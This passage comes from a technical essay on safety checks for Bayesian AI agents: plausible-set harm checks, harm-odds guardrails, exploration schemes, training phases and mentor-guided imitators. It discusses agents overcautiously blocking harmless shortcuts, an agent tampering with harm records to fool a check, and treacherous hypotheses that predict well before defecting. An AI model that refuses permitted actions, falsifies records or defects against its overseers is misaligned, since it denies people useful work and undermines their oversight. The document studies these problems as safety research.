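| Weight of the forbidding hypothesis | 0.00002 | 0.000999 |
| Weight of all others | 0.97998 | almost 0 |
| Is the forbidding hypothesis in the plausible set? | No | Yes |
| Highest risk for a shortcut in the set | 0.01%, if the others see no danger | 100% |
| Decision on a shortcut | Allow | Reject |

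At first the forbidding hypothesis has a weight far below the cut-off. Uneventful trips on the usual route then refute all but one of its rivals, which raises its weight about fiftyfold, to just above the cut-off. From then on, the check rejects every shortcut. The robot stays on its usual route, where the two remaining hypotheses make the same predictions, so the forbidding hypothesis never loses weight. One harmless trip by a shortcut at the beginning would have refuted it, and that test would have been easier then than later, because in this case experience makes the check more cautious.

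The mixture's estimate of the shortcut's risk is about 0.11%, so a check that used the average would allow it. An agent maximising expected reward would also take the shortcut if it expected to gain more than about 0.1%. The plausible-set check ignores the size of the gain, so it would reject the shortcut even if taking it halved the robot's travel time, or if the robot were carrying blood to a hospital.

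The product rule gives the same answer here, since the product is about 0.001 for the forbidding hypothesis and only 0.0001 for the truth. This rule can be even easier to manipulate, because if every other hypothesis gives an action a harm probability of exactly zero, a hypothesis that predicts certain harm has the largest product, however small its weight. The theorem for independent data avoids such cases by assuming that no two hypotheses predict the same data. A forbidding hypothesis and the truth violate this assumption, since they predict the same data as long as the agent avoids the forbidden action.

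Splitting weight among hypotheses can change the result of the plausible-set check, although it makes no difference to a mixture. A thousand hypotheses that predict the same disaster would all fall below the cut-off if each held a millionth of the belief. But several hypotheses that pass can each rule out a different shortcut, and together leave the robot nothing new to try.

### What a stricter cut-off gives up

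The designers could raise $\alpha$ to 0.002. The forbidding hypothesis would then be excluded, and the robot could try a shortcut. This would weaken the guarantee, because the bound's chance of failure has to exceed $\alpha$ divided by the truth's prior weight, which would rise from 4.5% to 10%. That may be a good trade. But if the forbidding hypothesis had 1% of the truth's weight, the designers would have to raise $\alpha$ to about 0.01 to exclude it. The bound would then hold only half the time, and at 0.02 there would be no guarantee.

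These are worst-case figures. In the example, the true hypothesis has 99.9% of the belief, so it would easily pass a much stricter cut-off. But nobody can tell from the evidence that it is true. If a bridge on each shortcut really is about to collapse, the forbidding hypothesis is correct, and the robot will go onto the bridge under the stricter cut-off.

Bengio and colleagues describe a case where designers would want the check to act on an untested warning. One hypothesis predicts whether harm has occurred, and another predicts whether the system has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the two predict the same data and the ratio of their weights stays fixed. An agent that tampered with the records would produce data that favor the second hypothesis. Before any tampering, both hypotheses are probably still in the plausible set if $\alpha$ is small enough, so the check can block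 the first attempt at tampering if the first hypothesis counts it as harm.

If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long and $\delta$ is 5%, the cut-off $\alpha$ must be below $0.05\times2^{-1000}$. Once the evidence has ruled out everything else, a punishing twin can pass this cut-off with an extra clause of 1,004 bits, which is long enough to specify a very elaborate policy. Under an expected-value rule, a twin with an extra clause of even 100 bits would have practically no influence. The paper lists overcaution as its first open problem and notes that simple theories consistent with any amount of data might predict harm from harmless actions.

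### Thirty bits

In the comments on Xu's exposition of the malign prior, Kosoy and Christiano disagreed about a related safeguard, the *confidence threshold*. A system with this safeguard acts only if nearly all its belief supports the action, and otherwise stops or asks a person. Kosoy pointed out that if the system stops at every slight disagreement, it will always stop. But if it tolerates some disagreement, malign hypotheses with an astronomical advantage can push the probability of the true hypothesis below the tolerated level of disagreement.

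Christiano's reply was that the truth therefore has to come within about 30 bits of the malign hypotheses. To derive the figure, suppose that the malign hypotheses together have $2^b$ times the weight of the truth and that the evidence has ruled out everything else. The truth's share of the belief is then $1/(1+2^b)$. If the system ignores dissent from a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its belief or less, the truth can stop it only if

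$$\frac{1}{1+2^b}>\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b<\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

Christiano assumed a threshold of 99.9999999%, so $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-9}$ and the limit is 29.9 bits. A system that required only 99% confidence would have a limit of 6.6 bits. If the malign hypotheses were 100 bits ahead, the system would have to stop even when hypotheses with less than $10^{-30}$ of its belief disagreed, so it would hardly ever act.

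Here the malign hypothesis says that an action is safe, and the faint warning comes from the true hypothesis. In the robot's case the faint warning is false, but a threshold treats both warnings alike. If it is sensitive enough to protect a truth that is 30 bits behind, it also lets a punishing twin stop the system when the twin's clause is up to about 30 bits long and no malign hypothesis is ahead. Stopping to ask does less damage than a permanent veto if somebody answers, but a system that asks about every 30-bit threat will ask very often.

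Neither Kosoy nor Christiano has estimated the gap, so 30 bits is a condition for the method to work, not a measurement of how far behind the truth is.

### Later designs

Two papers from 2026 handle low-weight warnings differently. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, returns to a single averaged estimate. It proposes training a system to approximate the Bayesian posterior, then withholding an output if the system predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. To evaluate actions, this guardrail needs a cautious default action to compare them with.

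Even after averaging, a hypothesis with little weight can block every action except the default, because this rule compares odds of harm. The safer the default, the less weight the hypothesis needs. Suppose the default is the robot's usual route, with a 0.01% risk of harm, and the mixture gives a shortcut a 0.11% risk. The shortcut's odds of harm are then eleven times as high, so a guardrail that allowed at most a tenfold increase would reject it. If the usual route carried a 0.1% risk, the same hypothesis would only double the odds, and the guardrail would allow the shortcut.

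The paper's guarantee applies to the harm that the posterior predicts, which may not match the real hazards. It also assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice. According to the paper, cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. Later observations can be added to the dataset for a future training run, but a rejected shortcut produces none.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the expected-value rule and make the imagined disaster worse. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. In a choice between two options, a forbidding hypothesis then needs a weight of only

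$$m>\frac{u-v}{u+L}$$

to block a deviation worth $u$ in favour of a policy worth $v$. To protect a policy worth 0.5 from a deviation worth 0.8, it needs more than 37.5% of the belief if the worst reward is 0, but only about 0.015% if $L$ is 1,999. Unlike the plausible-set check, this rule still takes the size of the gain into account.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety proof relies on hypotheses that predict disaster if a particular event happens. For any simple, checkable event, the universal prior contains a program that copies the ordinary predictions until the event first happens and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. They prove that if $L$ is large enough, the reward-maximising part of the agent is never the first to cause the event. Only a trusted mentor, who takes over when the agent's expected value drops too low, can cause it first. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the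 $L$ that the proof requires.

The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones because the programs penalize novelty, whether or not it is harmful. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that some harmless actions become unavailable. The agent also can't be the first to achieve something that is simple to describe but beyond every mentor's ability.

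## Getting the evidence anyway: forced exploration, training phases and trusted demonstrators

One harmless trip by a shortcut would disprove the delivery robot's hypothesis that every shortcut is deadly. But the trip is risky, because the bridge may really be about to collapse. Hospitals that test for penicillin allergies limit a similar risk by choosing low-risk patients and giving the dose where staff can treat a reaction. An artificial agent could run the test itself, operators could override its choices early on, or a trusted person could sometimes act in its place.

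### An agent that explores for information

Leike and Hutter attribute the dogmatic prior's lasting influence to a lack of exploration. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward before it knows much, so it keeps whatever bias its prior had. As a remedy, they point to BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013. BayesExp acts like AIXI most of the time, but it explores whenever it expects to learn enough, regardless of the effect on its reward.

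The expected information gain from a policy $\pi$ is

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,D\big(\nu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi}\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a hypothesis's predictions and the mixture's, over the agent's effective horizon. The gain is large when hypotheses with substantial weight disagree about what $\pi$ would bring. Random static on a screen adds nothing to it if every hypothesis agrees that the static is random.

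BayesExp compares the highest gain available with a threshold that falls towards zero over time. If the gain is higher, the agent follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy that maximises expected reward, and then compares again.

Suppose only two hypotheses are left, the truth and a forbidding copy with 99% of the belief, and one deviation would show which is right. The expected information gain from deviating is then $0.99\ln(1/0.99)+0.01\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 0.056. The weights don't change while the agent obeys, so AIXI can obey the forbidding hypothesis forever. BayesExp is sure to test it, because the expected gain stays at 0.056 while the threshold for exploring keeps falling toward zero. If the threshold at step $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$, it drops below 0.056 at about step 320, and BayesExp deviates.

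Lattimore proved that BayesExp is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if its effective horizon grows slowly enough compared with its age. This means that in every environment on its list, with probability one,

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Big(V^{*}_{\mu}(h_k)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_k)\Big)\;\to\;0,$$

where $h_k$ is the history at step $k$ and $V^{*}_{\mu}$ is the value of the best policy from that history onwards. The result holds for any universal prior, including a dogmatic one. Because the criterion concerns an average, the agent may go on making expensive mistakes forever, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its time. A stronger criterion would require the gap itself to shrink to zero, but Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can meet it in all computable environments.

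Exploration can't stop after one round of tests. A hypothesis may predict that a door stays locked until step $k$ and then leads to a high reward. A test at step 100 refutes only the versions with $k \le 100$. It also can't refute a warning that deviating becomes fatal at step 200. To be sure of finding the reward behind any such door, an agent has to keep testing for as long as it runs.

### When the warning is true

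In the example, the agent assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that deviating leads to hell, and it deviates anyway. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The agent may even test a likely danger before an unlikely one, because the expected information gain is highest when the two hypotheses are equally likely. The gain is the same whether the forbidding copy has 99% of the belief or 1%. If the copy had 0.1% instead of 99%, the gain would be only about 0.008, and the agent would wait until about step 16,000 before testing.

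Leike and Hutter's other objection is that an agent can meet the criterion by falling into a trap. Suppose one robot drives off a cliff at step 1,000 and gets reward 0 forever. From then on, no policy could do better, so the gap between its value and the best available value is zero. After a million steps, its average gap is at most 0.001. A second robot stays on a safe route worth 0.5 when it could have taken one worth 0.8, so its average gap is 0.3. The wrecked robot does better by this criterion. Regret compares each robot with the best policy followed from the beginning, so it counts all the reward the first robot lost by driving off the cliff.

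In a 2015 online discussion of Leike and Hutter's results, one participant hoped to find the minimum rate at which an agent needs to explore. Another replied that no rate could be right for every prior. Two theories of physics might fit all the data so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them might destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, and the agent has to get that probability from its prior.

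### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without calculating what it might learn. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, follows that hypothesis's best policy for an effective horizon, then draws again. If the true hypothesis has 1% of the weight and its forbidding copy has 99%, the agent ignores the warning in about one draw in a hundred. With a horizon of 459 steps, it takes about 45,000 steps on average to reach the first test. The agent tests improbable warnings sooner than probable ones, but how often it takes the risk doesn't depend on how severe the predicted disaster is. In every environment on the list, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best available value shrinks to zero. Falling into a trap can also close this gap, because it lowers the best value still available. But if the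 agent can recover from any mistake and its discounting meets certain conditions, its regret per step also shrinks to zero.

These results assume realizability, meaning that the true model is on the agent's list. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling without this assumption. In the simplest case, the agent has two actions and two models, each of which recommends a different action. The outcome depends on which model better fits the rewards from each action.

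Suppose, with invented figures, that a familiar action gives an average reward of 0.5 and a new one gives 0.8. One model correctly predicts 0.5 for the familiar action but predicts 0 for the new one. A second model predicts 0.2 for the familiar action and 0.7 for the new one. Under the first model, the familiar action is best, and rewards from that action support the model. The same is true of the second model and the new action. Dai and colleagues call this regime *self-confirming*. The agent eventually settles on one of the models, partly by chance. If it settles on the first, it gets 0.3 less reward per step, on average, than the new action would give.

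The second model is only approximately right, so it tends to lose weight whenever the agent takes the familiar action. The draws that could lead the agent to the new action become rarer and may stop altogether. If the list had contained the exact truth instead of the second model, taking the familiar action would not have changed the truth's weight relative to the first model. The agent would have kept drawing the truth now and then, and one of those draws would have led to the new action.

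In the opposite regime, which Dai and colleagues call *self-defeating*, each model fits worse than the other on the action it recommends, perhaps because it is too optimistic about that action. The agent keeps switching between the two models, so it goes on losing reward at a steady average rate. If one model fits better for both actions, the agent converges on that model, which helps only if it recommends the better action. Dai and colleagues expect that with many models, and under certain symmetry conditions, agents will settle on one or a few models more often than they will keep switching among all of them.

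### A training phase

In the 2015 discussion, Kosoy argued that there is no single correct prior and that developers should begin with a phase of pure learning. During this phase, the operators would override the agent's controls and make it produce varied outputs, including ones it would avoid under its prior, until it no longer believed in hell. She argued that all universal priors should lead to the same beliefs after enough training, but granted that a ridiculous prior would take extremely long.

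While the operators choose the actions, the agent only has to predict the results, so the bound of $\ln(1/w)$ applies to its forecasts. If those actions explore the environment thoroughly enough, the agent can learn to act optimally. But it is hard for the operators to know when to stop, because to check that the agent now values every untried policy correctly, they would already need to know the true environment.

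A critic in the discussion asked how operators would know that they had forced enough exploration. The critic imagined a prior that gives a large weight to an environment exactly like ours, except that many good things happen if the sun blows up. Training can't correct this belief, because no operator could blow up the sun to test it. This hypothesis predicts benefits rather than a disaster, but an agent that acted on it would cause a disaster in the course of refuting it.

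Some threats can also outlast training. Suppose the training phase lasts a million steps and refutes the hypothesis that deviating from a certain policy leads to hell. A version in which the punishment starts at step $2^{20}$, shortly after training ends, would survive. Specifying the start date makes the program longer, which lowers its weight under an unrigged universal prior. If the date takes ten bits, the delayed version has about a thousandth of the original's weight, so it can block only much smaller improvements. But a rigged prior can give the delayed version nearly all the weight. If the program contains simulated agents, they may also be able to recognise the end of training for themselves and wait until then to punish deviations.

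The critic also argued that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced, while one with a bad prior might still hold dangerous beliefs that no training could test. Training would be most useful for a prior between these extremes, one that becomes good after enough forced exploration, but the critic knew of no proposal for such a prior. Kosoy answered that even an agent with the right prior would need a learning phase, because at first it would not have worked out everything the prior implies. Kosoy's answer gives a reason to train the agent, but it doesn't solve the problem of the sun.

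Operators can make training safer than BayesExp if they know something the agent doesn't. They can send the robot down a shortcut they know is safe and keep it away from the cliff. If they know no more than the agent, forced exploration exposes them to the same dangers.

### An imitator that asks for help

An agent could also learn from what people choose to do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe such an agent in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about their paper on imitation. The agent's hypotheses predict what a demonstrator, such as a human operator, would do in each situation. The agent doesn't compare expected rewards, so no hypothesis can steer it by predicting disaster. But a malign hypothesis could make accurate predictions for a long time and then falsely predict that the demonstrator would do something catastrophic, which the agent might copy.

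To prevent this, the agent keeps a set of plausible models, much as the cautious harm check does. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to act and learns from what she does. In this invented example, the agent has two plausible models of a driver:

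| | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: usual route | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary day: shortcut | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary day: ask | – | – | 0.05 |
| Disputed day: usual route | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Disputed day: shortcut | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Disputed day: ask | – | – | 0.97 |

As long as the true model is in the set, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The action can also occur because the agent asks and she takes it. If she would take it with probability $d$, and the agent asks with probability $q$, the total probability of the action is at most

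$$d+q\,d=(1+q)\,d.$$

If the values of $q$ add up to at most $Q$ over every possible history, multiplying these factors shows that no event is more than $e^{Q}$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator always in charge. With $Q=5$, an accident that had a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would have a probability of at most about 148 in a million.

The paper's theorem is more general. It gives an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing and the environment never resets. The imitator also asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think their limits could be much tighter.

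They assume that the true model of the demonstrator has positive prior weight. This is easier to satisfy than the same assumption about the whole world, because the imitator can be larger than the person it models.

### How many questions it takes

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano showed that the agent may have to ask the demonstrator very often. Suppose there are $N$ equally weighted models, one of which is true, and $N$ decisions to make, one per day. On every day except one, a single false model predicts something different from all the others. On the remaining day, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action, and only the true model predicts something else. The agent can't tell which day that is, so it has to ask every day. With $N=2^{20}$, it asks about a million questions. If it followed a weighted vote instead, its only error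 would be to take the catastrophic action.

In this example the number of questions is $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. Christiano thought $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a model of a human, which would make such a method hopeless unless the agent began with a great deal of relevant data. Cohen said his proven bound was even worse than $1/w$, but he found the example implausible. He expected that at least half of the models with more weight than the true one would get an early observation wrong, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them. Later, the models that still outweighed the true one would be those that can predict well but give wrong predictions anyway. The number of questions would then depend on how much weight these treacherous models have compared with the true one.

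Kosoy sketched an algorithm that uses this comparison. She assumed that the true model has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that all malign models together have a weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The agent can therefore discard every model with a weight below $\delta$ at the start. The sketch is simplified to two actions, and each model outputs one of them. For each action, the agent adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that output it. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than $\varepsilon$, or if no surviving model outputs the other action, and otherwise it asks.

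Taking out the malign models could not reverse a lead of more than $\varepsilon$, and Kosoy assumes that a vote without them would be safe. When the agent does ask, the two sides are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, so the answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight as long as the total is much larger than $\varepsilon$. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, the total is comparable to $\varepsilon$. Each further question eliminates at least one model with a weight of $\delta$ or more, which can happen only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ times. The number of questions is therefore on the order of

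$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta=10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the first phase takes about 20 questions and the second on the order of 1,000. Without the limit on malign weight, the agent might need a billion questions.

Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for a demonstrator whose behaviour is fully predictable. If her behaviour is partly random, a malign model can shift the probabilities slightly without being detected immediately, and he expected the number of questions to grow with $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$. He thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would require at least $10^{30}$ questions.

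Kosoy suggested reducing this ratio by changing the prior. Much of the simulated agents' advantage comes from having shorter bridge rules. She would therefore draw the laws of physics from a universal prior but choose the bridge rule separately, as a random machine with a large number of parts, so that a long rule would be penalized little more than a short one. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy expected most flaws to affect the true hypothesis and the malign ones about equally.

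The sketch also assumes that asking is always at least as safe as acting. Kosoy said people should question this assumption, and Christiano asked whether many systems might stop and wait for help at the same time.

### Mentors for agents that seek reward

In 2020 Cohen and Hutter described a pessimistic agent that, unlike an imitator, tries to do better than its mentor, but relies on the mentor to explore. It keeps a set of the hypotheses about the world that it gives the most weight, judges each policy by its worst value under any of them, and can let the mentor act for a step. They proved that the agent's value eventually comes close to the mentor's or exceeds it, while the agent hands over control less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

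Like the harm check, this agent obeys a forbidding hypothesis even when that hypothesis has very little weight, but the mentor can provide evidence that refutes it. Suppose the delivery robot hands a trip to a human driver, who takes a shortcut because she knows the road and arrives safely. The hypothesis that every shortcut certainly causes harm gave this outcome probability zero, so the trip permanently rules out that hypothesis. If the bridge had been about to collapse, a driver who knew about it would have stayed away. However, her trip doesn't refute the hypothesis that every other shortcut is deadly, and this longer hypothesis may still have enough weight to enter the set.

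Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* (2019) combines a variant of Thompson sampling with an advisor. The agent acts on a sampled hypothesis but lets the advisor act when its own choice might lead into a trap. Kosoy proved a limit on regret without assuming that the environment is free of traps, though only for finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions. The advisor must never take an action that permanently lowers the reward within reach, and she must have a fixed minimum chance of taking a best action in every situation. She doesn't have to be good at the task. If she takes the best action 5% of the time and other safe actions the rest of the time, the agent sees the best one after 20 delegations on average. Once the agent has learned which action is best, it can take that action every time.

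### What the demonstrator is willing to do

A demonstrator helps because she knows what is safe and so tries things the agent never would. But her actions provide no direct evidence about the results of anything she avoids. For example, a doctor who trusts every record of a penicillin allergy never gives penicillin to patients with such a record. An agent that imitated her would withhold it too, and a pessimistic agent with her as its mentor would not find out which of these patients could take it. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this doctor, because she has no chance of taking the best action for a patient whose record is wrong. But a doctor in an allergy clinic gives test doses as part of her job, and an agent that handed cases to her would soon have evidence of which patients can take penicillin.

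A demonstrator won't blow up the sun to test a promise about what would follow, so an agent that believes the promise can't learn the outcome from her. It would have to take her refusal as a reason not to try. The imitator does this automatically, because it gives an action almost no probability if any plausible model predicts that she would almost never take it. For the same reason, it almost never takes a harmless action that she avoids out of habit.
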